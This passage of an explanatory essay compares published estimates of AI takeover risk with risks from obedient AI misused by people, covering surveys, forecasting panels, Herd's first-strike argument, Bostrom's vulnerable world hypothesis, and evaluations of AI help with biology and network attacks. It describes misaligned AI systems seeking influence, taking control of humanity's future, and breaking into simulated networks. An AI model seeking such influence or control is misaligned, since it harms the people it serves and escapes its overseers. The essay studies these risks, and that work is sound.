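The philosopher William MacAskill provides m but no usable n. In an endnote to his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the risk of misaligned AI takeover this century at around 3%, and wrote that most of the risk we face comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. The forecaster Eli Lifland quotes and disputes the note in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (elifland, 2022). The quotation doesn't make clear whether "the risk" means all the risk this century or just the risk of takeover. Lifland appears to read it as takeover risk, since he complains that it gives the wrong impression of how a takeover would probably happen.

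We can't subtract the 3% takeover risk from the war scenarios, because a government at war might rush a misaligned system into use. If war and takeover were separate and war made up most of the total, the remaining risk would be above 3%. That is a very weak conclusion, and it needs two assumptions that MacAskill doesn't state. By 2025 he was describing takeover risk as high but not extremely high, and gave 1% to 40% as an example.

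Lifland put the chance of AI takeover this century at 35%. He multiplied the probabilities of six steps from a report by Joe Carlsmith, starting with an 80% chance that building sufficiently dangerous AI becomes possible and affordable by 2100. He also criticised MacAskill for discussing the dangers of aligned AI before discussing takeover, when nobody yet knows how to align an AGI. This is a reasonable complaint about priorities if takeover is ten times as likely as MacAskill thought, but it doesn't affect how dangerous the world would be once alignment was solved.

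Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a July 2026 interview that AI had a 70% chance of going horribly wrong. According to Ryuta Hamamoto's analysis of the interview, he meant a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, though many people took him to mean extinction. If all 70 percentage points are misalignment, the other 30 cover every other outcome, good or bad. The remaining risk derived from his figure is the share of those 30 points that consists of other catastrophes. It is zero if there are none, 50% if they make up 15 points, and 100% if they make up all 30. His estimate therefore doesn't determine the remaining risk.

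In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, MichaelDickens (2026) says he can't see how the probability of extinction could be below 25% on the current trajectory. That figure can't serve as n because it leaves out catastrophes that people would survive.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related point with some simple mathematics. Let C be a sudden civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, and E the event that humanity meets one of the existential endpoints under assessment. Then:

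P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The last term includes people permanently losing power without a sudden disaster. Leaving it out requires explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. An estimate that counts only sudden catastrophes would miss much of what worries Duvenaud and most of Critch's 50%.

### The figures side by side

The last column is this reference's arithmetic throughout.

| Author and date | Outcome and period | Misalignment (m) | Other AI dangers (n) | Derived remaining risk |
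|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, April 2023 | Irreversible damage to the future within ten years of powerful AI | 22% | 24% | About 31% |
| Critch, 2024 | Extinction by about 2050 | 35% | 50% | About 77% |
| Adelstein, 2025 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment; "near future" for n | 2.6% | About 8% | About 8% |
| MacAskill, 2022 | AI takeover this century | About 3% | No separate figure | Can't be derived |
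| Lifland, 2022 | AI takeover this century | 35% | No separate figure | Can't be derived |
| Duvenaud, August 2025 | Loss of almost everything he values by 2100 | Part of 70–80% | Part of 70–80% | Can't be derived |
| Dickens, March 2026 | Extinction on the current trajectory | Part of 25% or more | Part of 25% or more | Can't be derived |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | AI systems take control | 70% | No separate figure | Can't be derived |

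The derived figures run from 8% to 77%, but averaging them would be a mistake because they cover different outcomes. Critch counts only extinction, while Christiano also counts dystopias. Christiano's most comparable estimate is a 9% chance that most people die for reasons other than a takeover, which gives a derived 12% with alignment solved. Compared with Critch's 77%, this puts the two even further apart than the table suggests. Extinction's share of doom also varies between people. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so extinction makes up at least three-quarters of his total. In Christiano's forecast, scenarios where most people die account for no more than 20 of the 46 percentage points.

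The estimates also cover different periods. Christiano's ends ten years after powerful AI arrives. A loss of human influence that took forty years would count fully in Duvenaud's estimate but perhaps not at all in Christiano's, even if they agreed on how it would happen. Some of the difference between the 8% and 31% figures may arise because one covers "the near future" and the other covers a decade that might not start for some time.

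Some authors' figures also include worlds in which nobody builds advanced AI. Christiano's figures count from the arrival of powerful AI, so they assume it is built. MacAskill's 3% covers the whole century, and Lifland infers from the rest of the endnote that MacAskill gave transformative AI only about a 33% chance by 2100. If takeover requires such AI, dividing 3% by 33% gives a risk of about 9% once it exists. The same calculation with Lifland's 35% and his 80% chance of transformative AI gives about 44%. Lifland's estimate of m is therefore about twelve times MacAskill's in the table, but only about five times as high when both assume transformative AI. Any estimate of n they had given would need the same adjustment.

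The derived figures are also conditional on our learning that alignment has been solved, and that news should normally reassure us about the other dangers too. But Dickens thinks that if we solve alignment on anything like our present course, it will be because we got lucky, not because civilisation took the problem as seriously as it deserved. If he is right, we would learn very little from that news about how careful people are, and we should be about as worried about coups and wars as before.

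Finally, every n in the table comes from someone imagining a world still worried about misalignment. Christiano said his estimates already allow for people doing their best to prevent AI risk. He guessed that the 15% chance of takeover by AI that people build would be more like 50% if nobody tried to avoid it. If alignment were solved, some of that effort could go towards preventing wars and pandemics instead, and n might fall. But measures that reduce one risk could also increase another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting powerful models to governments and trusted parties, which helps with some dangers but is the opposite of what one would want if the main worry is concentration of power.

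## What do surveys, forecasting groups and scenario models add?

The remaining risks derived from Christiano's, Critch's and Adelstein's estimates range from 8% to 77%. Asking many people might give a steadier answer, because individual errors partly cancel out, but groups have seldom estimated the remaining risk. Most have estimated the total danger, ranked the dangers or named the most likely one, without giving separate figures for misalignment (m) and everything else (n).

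### Dividing up a catastrophe

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely it was that each of several scenarios was responsible. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI:

- A single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
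- Many systems accidentally learn to seek influence during training, and fail catastrophically once they are powerful enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.

The other two were a war between humans that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse. There was also an "other" option.

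The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%. War and misuse together got 26% on average, which leaves about a quarter for "other". At least a few respondents used "other" for variations on the misalignment scenarios, so not all of that quarter belongs in n.

Respondents had to assume that an AI catastrophe would occur, so these percentages are shares of the total risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain and someone who puts the odds at one in a thousand could give the same answers. Calculating the remaining risk also requires the total probability of catastrophe, which the researchers' public summary left out. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reported a median of about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%.

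With a 10% total, the remaining risk works out to about 3% if everything under "other" is misalignment and about 5% if none of it is. With a 50% total, the same shares would give 21% to 34%. Even the 3–5% range is unreliable, because it applies average shares to a median total, and people with high totals may well divide them differently from people with low ones.

Respondents also disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one person put the probability at 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10% or less. Their median self-rated confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant they had picked their answers at random. Their concerns also seem to have differed slightly by job. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, and people in technical work worried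 more about misalignment.

### Samotsvety's forecasts

Samotsvety is a group of forecasters, many with strong track records on questions about nearer events. Samotsvety (2022) combined the forecasts of 11 members and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38%, assuming that AGI is developed by 2070. This figure includes catastrophes without misalignment. The newsletter Future Matters reported that roughly four fifths of the group's estimated AI risk came from takeover. That makes m about 30% and n just under 8%, so the derived remaining risk is about 11%.

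The group's own post doesn't give the four-fifths figure. The forecasters gave a 25% chance of misaligned takeover by 2100, without assuming that anyone builds AGI, and an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Dividing 25% by 81% gives a 31% takeover risk given transformative AI, which is about four fifths of 38%, so the newsletter may have got its figure this way. But the 38% assumes AGI arrives by 2070, while the 31% assumes transformative AI arrives by 2100. Earlier AGI leaves less time to make it safe, so the takeover risk given AGI by 2070 could be higher than 31%. If it were 34%, the derived remaining risk would fall to about 6%.

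Because n is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers, a change of a few points in m nearly halves it. A forecaster who wants to know the remaining risk would do much better to estimate n directly.

Five of the 11 forecasters hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk, before they joined the group. Their combined total was 23%, compared with 38% for the whole group, and they put takeover by 2100 at 14%. Dividing by their 86% chance of transformative AI gives a takeover risk of about 16%, and a derived remaining risk of about 8%. That is not far below the whole group's 11%, despite the large gap in totals. The forecasters with closer ties to the movement seem to have been more pessimistic mainly about misalignment.

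*Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) revised the group's dates for AGI in January 2023, but we can't infer from those dates how the risk divides.

### A model built from scenarios

The contest essay discussed in the first section takes a different approach. It starts with a total and works out how to divide it.

The total comes mostly from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts. In May 2023, forecasters there gave a 38% chance that the human population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period by 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be responsible if a global catastrophe happened. Multiplying these gives 17%. The essay then divides by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 to get a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe given AGI. This step is doubtful because the Metaculus forecasts run to 2100 and include catastrophes caused by AGI that arrives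 after 2070 or by less capable AI.

The essay divides the 26% using a tree with four branching points. These are whether competition between developers is intense or mild, whether progress from AGI to superintelligence is fast or slow, whether one system comes to dominate or several do, and whether the AI is misaligned or aligned. Every probability in the tree assumes that a catastrophe happens. One path, for example, has intense competition (60%), slow progress (50%), several powerful systems (70%) and aligned AI (35%). Multiplying these shows that this path accounts for about 7% of catastrophes.

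For each of the 16 paths, the essay then estimates how often the catastrophe involves loss of control and how often humanity never recovers. Out of every 100 catastrophes, 35 involve loss of control, and 22 of those are unrecoverable. Of the other 65, 23 are unrecoverable. Multiplying these unrecoverable shares by 26% gives 5.7% for loss of control and 6.0% for everything else. The formula then gives a remaining risk of 6.4%.

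That figure equates loss of control with misalignment, but the two are different in this model. Misaligned AI is present in 64% of the catastrophes, but only 35% involve loss of control, so at least 29% involve misaligned AI that people still control. Solving alignment would change those worlds too, and might prevent some of their catastrophes.

We can avoid this problem by using the tree's other result, that 36% of catastrophes happen in worlds with aligned AI. That number doesn't mean aligned AI has a 36% chance of ending in catastrophe. To find that chance we need Bayes' rule:

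P(catastrophe | aligned) = P(aligned | catastrophe) × P(catastrophe) / P(aligned)

The essay puts the chance of catastrophe in worlds with AGI at 26%, and the share of those catastrophes that happen with aligned AI at 36%. It doesn't give P(aligned), the share of all worlds with AGI in which the AI is aligned. If P(aligned) is 50%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.36 × 0.26 / 0.5, or about 19%, in aligned worlds and 33% in misaligned ones. If P(aligned) is 30%, the chances are 31% and 24%, so catastrophe would be more likely with aligned AI than with misaligned AI. The risk in aligned worlds is higher in the second case because the same number of catastrophes is spread over fewer aligned worlds.

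These totals include catastrophes that humanity would recover from. In the model, 45% of catastrophes are unrecoverable, and according to the essay, recovery would generally be harder when AI is misaligned. The existential risk in aligned worlds would therefore be at most about 8% in the first case and 14% in the second.

A deeper problem with the 36% is that the tree is supposed to describe worlds where a catastrophe happens, but the reasons given for its alignment figures are about the world in general. For example, the essay says that fast progress leaves less time to align an AGI and that intense competition gives developers less incentive to be safe. These are good reasons to expect misaligned AI whether or not there is a catastrophe. If 36% is also the share of all worlds with aligned AI, Bayes' rule gives a 26% chance of catastrophe with or without alignment. The tree would then assume,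 without argument, that alignment makes no difference to the risk.

### Newer panels

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the dangers directly. It reports the views of 272 experts who took part in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, both if nobody adds new safeguards and if governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

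| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

So these experts considered the dangers from people at least as likely as misalignment over five years. But their threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low. An event would count if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions. In 2025, victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI. A cyberattack five times as costly would count as a catastrophe. It would be terrible, but people would recover from it, so the 21% can't serve as n for an existential catastrophe.

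One crisis could count under both headings, so it would also be wrong to add 21% and 18% to get 39%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe. They list a separate risk called "dangerous capabilities", at 21.5%, which covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so a different set of experts rated each one, with as few as 34 answering for some risks. Someone who specialises in a danger may well think it more likely than other experts do.

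*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the May and June 2026 results of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). Panelists estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 10% if AI progresses rapidly by 2030 and 2% if it progresses slowly. Neither figure separates misalignment from misuse, and a coup that killed few people wouldn't count.

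Another question put to the same panel is closer to the risk that would remain if alignment were solved. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are currently classed as authoritarian. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them by 2040. Without any assumption about AI progress, the experts expected the number to stay roughly the same. This suggests that they consider AI a real threat to democracy. But countries can return to democracy, so backsliding isn't in itself an existential catastrophe. The experts also weren't asked to assume that alignment had been solved.

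In February 2026, people working on existential risk met at the Summit on Existential Security, and 59 of them let the organisers publish their survey answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25%. They didn't divide this estimate by cause, but 43 of the 59 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from taking over with AI. On average, they leaned slightly towards putting less effort into preventing takeover by misaligned AI.

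William MacAskill ran a smaller survey at the summit, with 16 responses. He asked where people would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. This is a ranking of priorities, so it can't be turned into probabilities. MacAskill estimated that the communities working on these problems put perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into extreme concentration of power. A respondent could think an AI takeover far more likely than a human takeover and still rank human takeover first, because so few people are working on it.

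The summit was also selective. One critic argued that the organisers invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, gave them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented their answers as the views of leaders in the field. An organiser replied that attendees' own votes decided which memos got the most attention, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Even if the organiser is right, the respondents had already chosen to make a career of working on existential risk.

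### How reliable are these numbers?

There is a strong case against relying on surveys, forecasting groups or scenario models. Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate in a report on AI takeover moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. Reviewers of the report who gave their own figures for the same steps reached totals that differed by about six orders of magnitude. In the discussion of *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* (Lifland, 2022), a reader noticed that the group's 25% for takeover was about ten times an estimate from Metaculus. Others joked that one possible reason for the gap was that forecasters would never lose points for wrongly predicting survival.

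More discussion doesn't seem to resolve the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes discussions between people who were worried about AI and people who weren't. The two groups began roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and neither moved much. The researchers also looked for near-term events that might settle the argument, but they expected one of the best they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

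Forecasts about nearer events at least offer a way to check forecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. If AI did this many years before 2040, it would be some evidence that progress is faster than the panel expected, though it wouldn't refute the 60% forecast. Faster progress would matter because the panel's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress.

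The surveys are also less independent than they look. Most of the Samotsvety forecasters had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report. The contest essay took most of the variables in its tree from an article co-written by Clarke, who also ran the 2020 survey. When people have read the same few works, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models to estimate existential risk from AI. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human AI researchers. But the models had learned from overlapping text, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that they were probably not making independent judgements.

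The models gave loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of answers and malicious use in almost none. The 88% does not measure loss of control's share of the risk. A model that assigned 60% of the risk to loss of control and 40% to malicious use would give loss of control as the most likely cause every time, and the results would not show the risk from malicious use.

Lifland, who organised Samotsvety's forecasts, suggested treating such numbers as a few data points among many. He also thought that wide ranges were normal for questions this hard, and that a narrow one might mean people were copying each other. There is also a practical argument for using the numbers. A funder choosing between alignment research and work to prevent coups has to guess how the dangers compare, and writing the guess down lets other people see it and argue with it, even if it doesn't make the guess accurate.

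These replies are a better guide to the share of risk that doesn't come from misalignment than to the amount of risk that would remain. If a gloomy mood doubles both m and n, that share stays the same. It is about a fifth in Samotsvety's figures, between a quarter and a half in the 2020 survey, and about half in the contest essay. These estimates are broadly similar, and none of them makes the other dangers negligible. But the remaining risk also depends on how high the estimates are, and it would be less than 1% if Samotsvety's figures were all ten times too high.

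The definition of catastrophe could push the figures in the other direction. For the adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute first wanted to include permanent dystopias. Its researchers struggled to write clear rules for judging whether one had occurred, so they settled on extinction and unrecoverable collapse. That makes sense for a forecasting question, but it excludes a permanent dictatorship that leaves most of its subjects alive. When the institute asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The two groups were much closer on these harms than on extinction and collapse, though the much longer period probably explains part of the change.

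## How could people cause a catastrophe with AI that does what it is told?

Someone who wants to release a deadly pathogen would want an AI that follows instructions, and intent alignment would give them one. The user could be one angry person, a terrorist group or a government with a secret weapons programme. Biological and cyber attacks get the most attention because they depend heavily on knowledge and software, which AI can supply directly, whereas building a fleet of killer drones would still require a factory.

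An existential catastrophe would take an attack far worse than any in history, or a great many smaller ones.

### Would solving alignment end in a race to attack first?

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) describes how obedient AI could lead to disaster. Herd, who works on alignment himself, expects a chain of events:

1. Developers solve alignment and build AGI that follows orders. The people in charge like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's, and Herd thinks obedience is easier to achieve than good values anyway.
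2. Nobody stops others from building AGI too. That would take a "pivotal act", a drastic step such as sabotaging every rival project and then watching the world for new ones. If AI progress is fairly slow, early AGI can't do this safely. The attempt could fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge may not have the nerve.
3. AGI spreads to more and more people, and it becomes able to improve itself.
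4. Whoever attacks first probably wins. They tell their AGI to hide, build its own factories, and keep getting smarter and inventing weapons until it has one that works.
5. Someone vicious gives that order while better people are still hoping for peace. The result is extinction or a permanent dystopia.

Herd compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if nobody attacked. There is only one round, so nobody can punish an attacker later. Every new owner of AGI adds another player.

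The argument depends most on AGI spreading and on the first attacker having the advantage. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which is an encouraging precedent for limiting AGI's spread. But a bomb needs material that is very hard to make, while a trained AI model is a file that anyone can copy. The main physical limit on AGI's spread is computer chips. One reader suggested a treaty under which new AI chips would stop working without regular authorisation, which might delay AGI for decades. Herd doubted that states would comply, and thought the world probably already had enough chips to create AGI once algorithms improved.

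Even if he is right, someone who owns an AGI can't necessarily take over the world with it. A government running the same model in huge data centres would badly outmatch a person running it on a few computers. If a hidden project starts with 1% of the world's AI capacity and everyone's capacity doubles at the same rate, its share stays at 1%. To win, the project must either grow faster than everyone else, perhaps because others hold back for safety, or have weapons that favour the attacker so strongly that 1% is enough.

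Herd relies mainly on the weapons, since explosions are harder to stop than to set off by surprise. He also cites Eli Tyre's more systematic version, which assumes that the decisive weapon favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that someone can develop it cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds these assumptions reasonable because attackers can choose the kind of weapon that meets them. That is a good reason to expect attackers to have some advantage, but it doesn't show that such a weapon exists.

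One reader objected that the argument contradicts itself. If attacking first wins, a well-meaning group could also move first and stop AGI from spreading, so a pivotal act isn't so hard. If a pivotal act is too hard, a successful attacker couldn't stop someone else from building a new AI and replacing the attacker.

Herd replied that a pivotal act might be possible but bloody, so decent people would put it off and someone with fewer scruples would act first. This answers the charge of contradiction, but it makes the argument depend much more on psychology. It now requires that ruthless people would accept a level of bloodshed that decent people wouldn't, and that the decent people don't change their minds as the danger grows.

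Two days after publishing, Herd added that he now thought the danger was so obvious that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before it spread, even at some risk. He thought a handful of governments with superintelligence could coexist for a while, but not forever. He hoped the first groups would declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible, share the benefits of their AI, and then use their obedient AI to work out value alignment.

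Another reader gave three reasons to doubt this: a pivotal act would be illegal, no AI company had shown any sign of planning one, and the United States didn't stop the Soviet Union from getting the atomic bomb. That reader thought it unreasonable to be more than about 80% confident that the American government would block every rival in time. If it did, one government could decide who on Earth may build AI. In Herd's revised story, the risk from large numbers of attackers is therefore lower, but much more depends on who controls the first AGI.

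### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Herd's argument combines two dangers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In the first, a technology makes mass destruction so easy that a few people with terrible motives could cause it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In the second, a technology gives ordinary, self-interested leaders a reason to attack, for instance because whoever strikes first survives. The second danger mostly concerns war between states.

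The hypothesis itself is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No global body can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
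- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Alignment doesn't change any of these, but it could make destruction easier by giving everyone in the apocalyptic residual a patient and very capable assistant.

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and warned about relying too much on governance to prevent it. Bostrom's "devastation" also includes events well short of an existential catastrophe, such as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of the world economy that lasts more than a decade. The hypothesis could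 therefore be true even if humanity would always recover.

### How do tiny chances add up?

Suppose that each person or group able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year. If there are N of them and they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is:

1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)

Here p is the yearly chance for each actor. If defences stop a share d of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, p falls to p × (1 − d). The figures below are invented, but they show how much the number of actors matters.

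| Actors with the ability | Attempts stopped | Chance in one year | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | None | 1% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | None | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 1% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.98% | 0.02% | 1% |

If only ten people are able to cause a catastrophe, the danger is negligible. If a million are, catastrophe is more likely than not in the first year, even if people are no more malicious. Limiting the ability to 10,000 people reduces the risk as much as stopping 99% of attempts by a million people. Either measure alone still leaves a 39% chance of catastrophe over 50 years, which is far too high. If a million people keep the ability, defences have to stop 99.98% of attempts to bring the risk over the same period down to 1%.

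The calculation assumes that each actor succeeds or fails independently, which overstates the risk if they could all fail for the same reason. If there is a 50% chance that the weapon doesn't work as people fear, the total risk can't go above 50%, even with a billion actors. Imitation would instead raise the risk, because after one successful attack everyone would know it was possible, and some people would copy it.

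The risk also depends on how many attacks it takes to devastate civilisation. In the formula, halving the number of actors roughly halves a small risk. But Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only about 5% or 10%, because we don't know how destructive each attack would be. Suppose the number of attackers needed could be anything from one to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. If 1,000 people are willing to attack, the chance of devastation is 75%, and with 500 it is still about 67%. Modestly restricting access, or modestly reducing the number of people who want to do harm, might therefore lower the risk very little.

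For this reason Bostrom concludes that a general solution would need extremely effective policing, possibly including constant surveillance of everyone. He calculates that surveillance costing about $140 per person per year would take less than 1% of the world economy. Such a system would also be very useful to a dictator.

### Does AI help amateurs with biology?

A single biological attack could plausibly kill far more people than a single cyberattack, so it matters whether AI helps people do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory on five tasks that model how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could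 use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best AI models of the time, with their safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though even this gap narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

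This is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 didn't turn amateurs into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Before the trial, experts and superforecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, overestimating both how well novices would do on their own and how much AI would help them.

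The trial is better evidence about laboratory skills than about catastrophe. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask anyone to complete a whole project, so a real attacker would face a harder task. But a real attacker might also have some training, more than eight weeks, a few colleagues and a much newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and point out that novices may be unable to spot an AI's mistakes, whereas trained researchers can. The trial didn't test people who know some biology but lack one or two important skills, and they may be the group to worry about.

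The study also couldn't measure how many people would attempt an attack because of AI, since its participants were paid volunteers who attended scheduled sessions. In the calculation above, making each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed raises a small risk by about 40%. If AI convinced ten times as many malicious people that an attack was worth attempting, the risk would rise about tenfold, even if their laboratory skills didn't improve.

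### How good is AI at cyberattacks?

AI has advanced much further in hacking, where it can do all the work itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has built simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks, which was small and weakly defended. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

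By December, models were also passing harder tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier simulations.

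The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and no security team was watching the network. Tests on real software and hardware had more mixed results. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the hardest "Elite" challenges.

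OpenAI nevertheless gave GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" rating for cyber capability, and AISI agreed that the results supported this. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The threshold doesn't take into account how likely someone is to use the model to cause a catastrophe, or how many people would die if they did.

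To kill millions of people, a cyberattack would probably have to go far beyond a company's network and damage power, water, hospitals or weapons systems, and keep them from recovering. Models have made some progress towards attacking such systems. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview broke through a simulated industrial control system in three of ten tries. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned, in *Cyber chief*, that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks could do great damage, but people can repair a power grid, and it is hard to see how a blackout alone would permanently ruin humanity's future. Cyberattacks seem more dangerous when they contribute to something else, such as a war or the theft of an AI model that has no safeguards.

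### Can defenders keep up?

Defenders use AI too. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (June 2026) describes weekly sessions in which British officials used frontier models to look for flaws in the government's public code. Software makers have also been fixing flaws at record rates. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. A single fix can protect millions of computers, so finding flaws quickly could eventually favour defenders.

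For now, the NCSC thinks attackers have the easier job. In Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), one of its senior officials warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital that lets an AI rewrite its systems could end up with systems that don't work, whereas criminals don't mind breaking things. When the warning appeared in September, nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in patches. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The agency blamed this partly on cheap, capable open models, but none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Organisations that install updates promptly and protect their passwords should still stop many of these attacks.

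NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals much. This is somewhat reassuring, because most criminals want money and have no interest in ending civilisation. In the many-actors calculation, N would still rise while the share of people who want a catastrophe stayed about the same, so the total danger could grow a great deal.

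The balance is different in biology. Attackers face physical bottlenecks, such as getting materials and learning to handle them, which AI software alone can't remove. Governments can also restrict the relevant materials and equipment. Bostrom approves of such limits but notes that they fail when the ingredients are already widely available. Defence is also slower than patching software, because people have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions of people. Robots that do laboratory work could ease the attackers' bottlenecks much more than they would speed up a vaccination campaign.

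### Why refusal isn't enough

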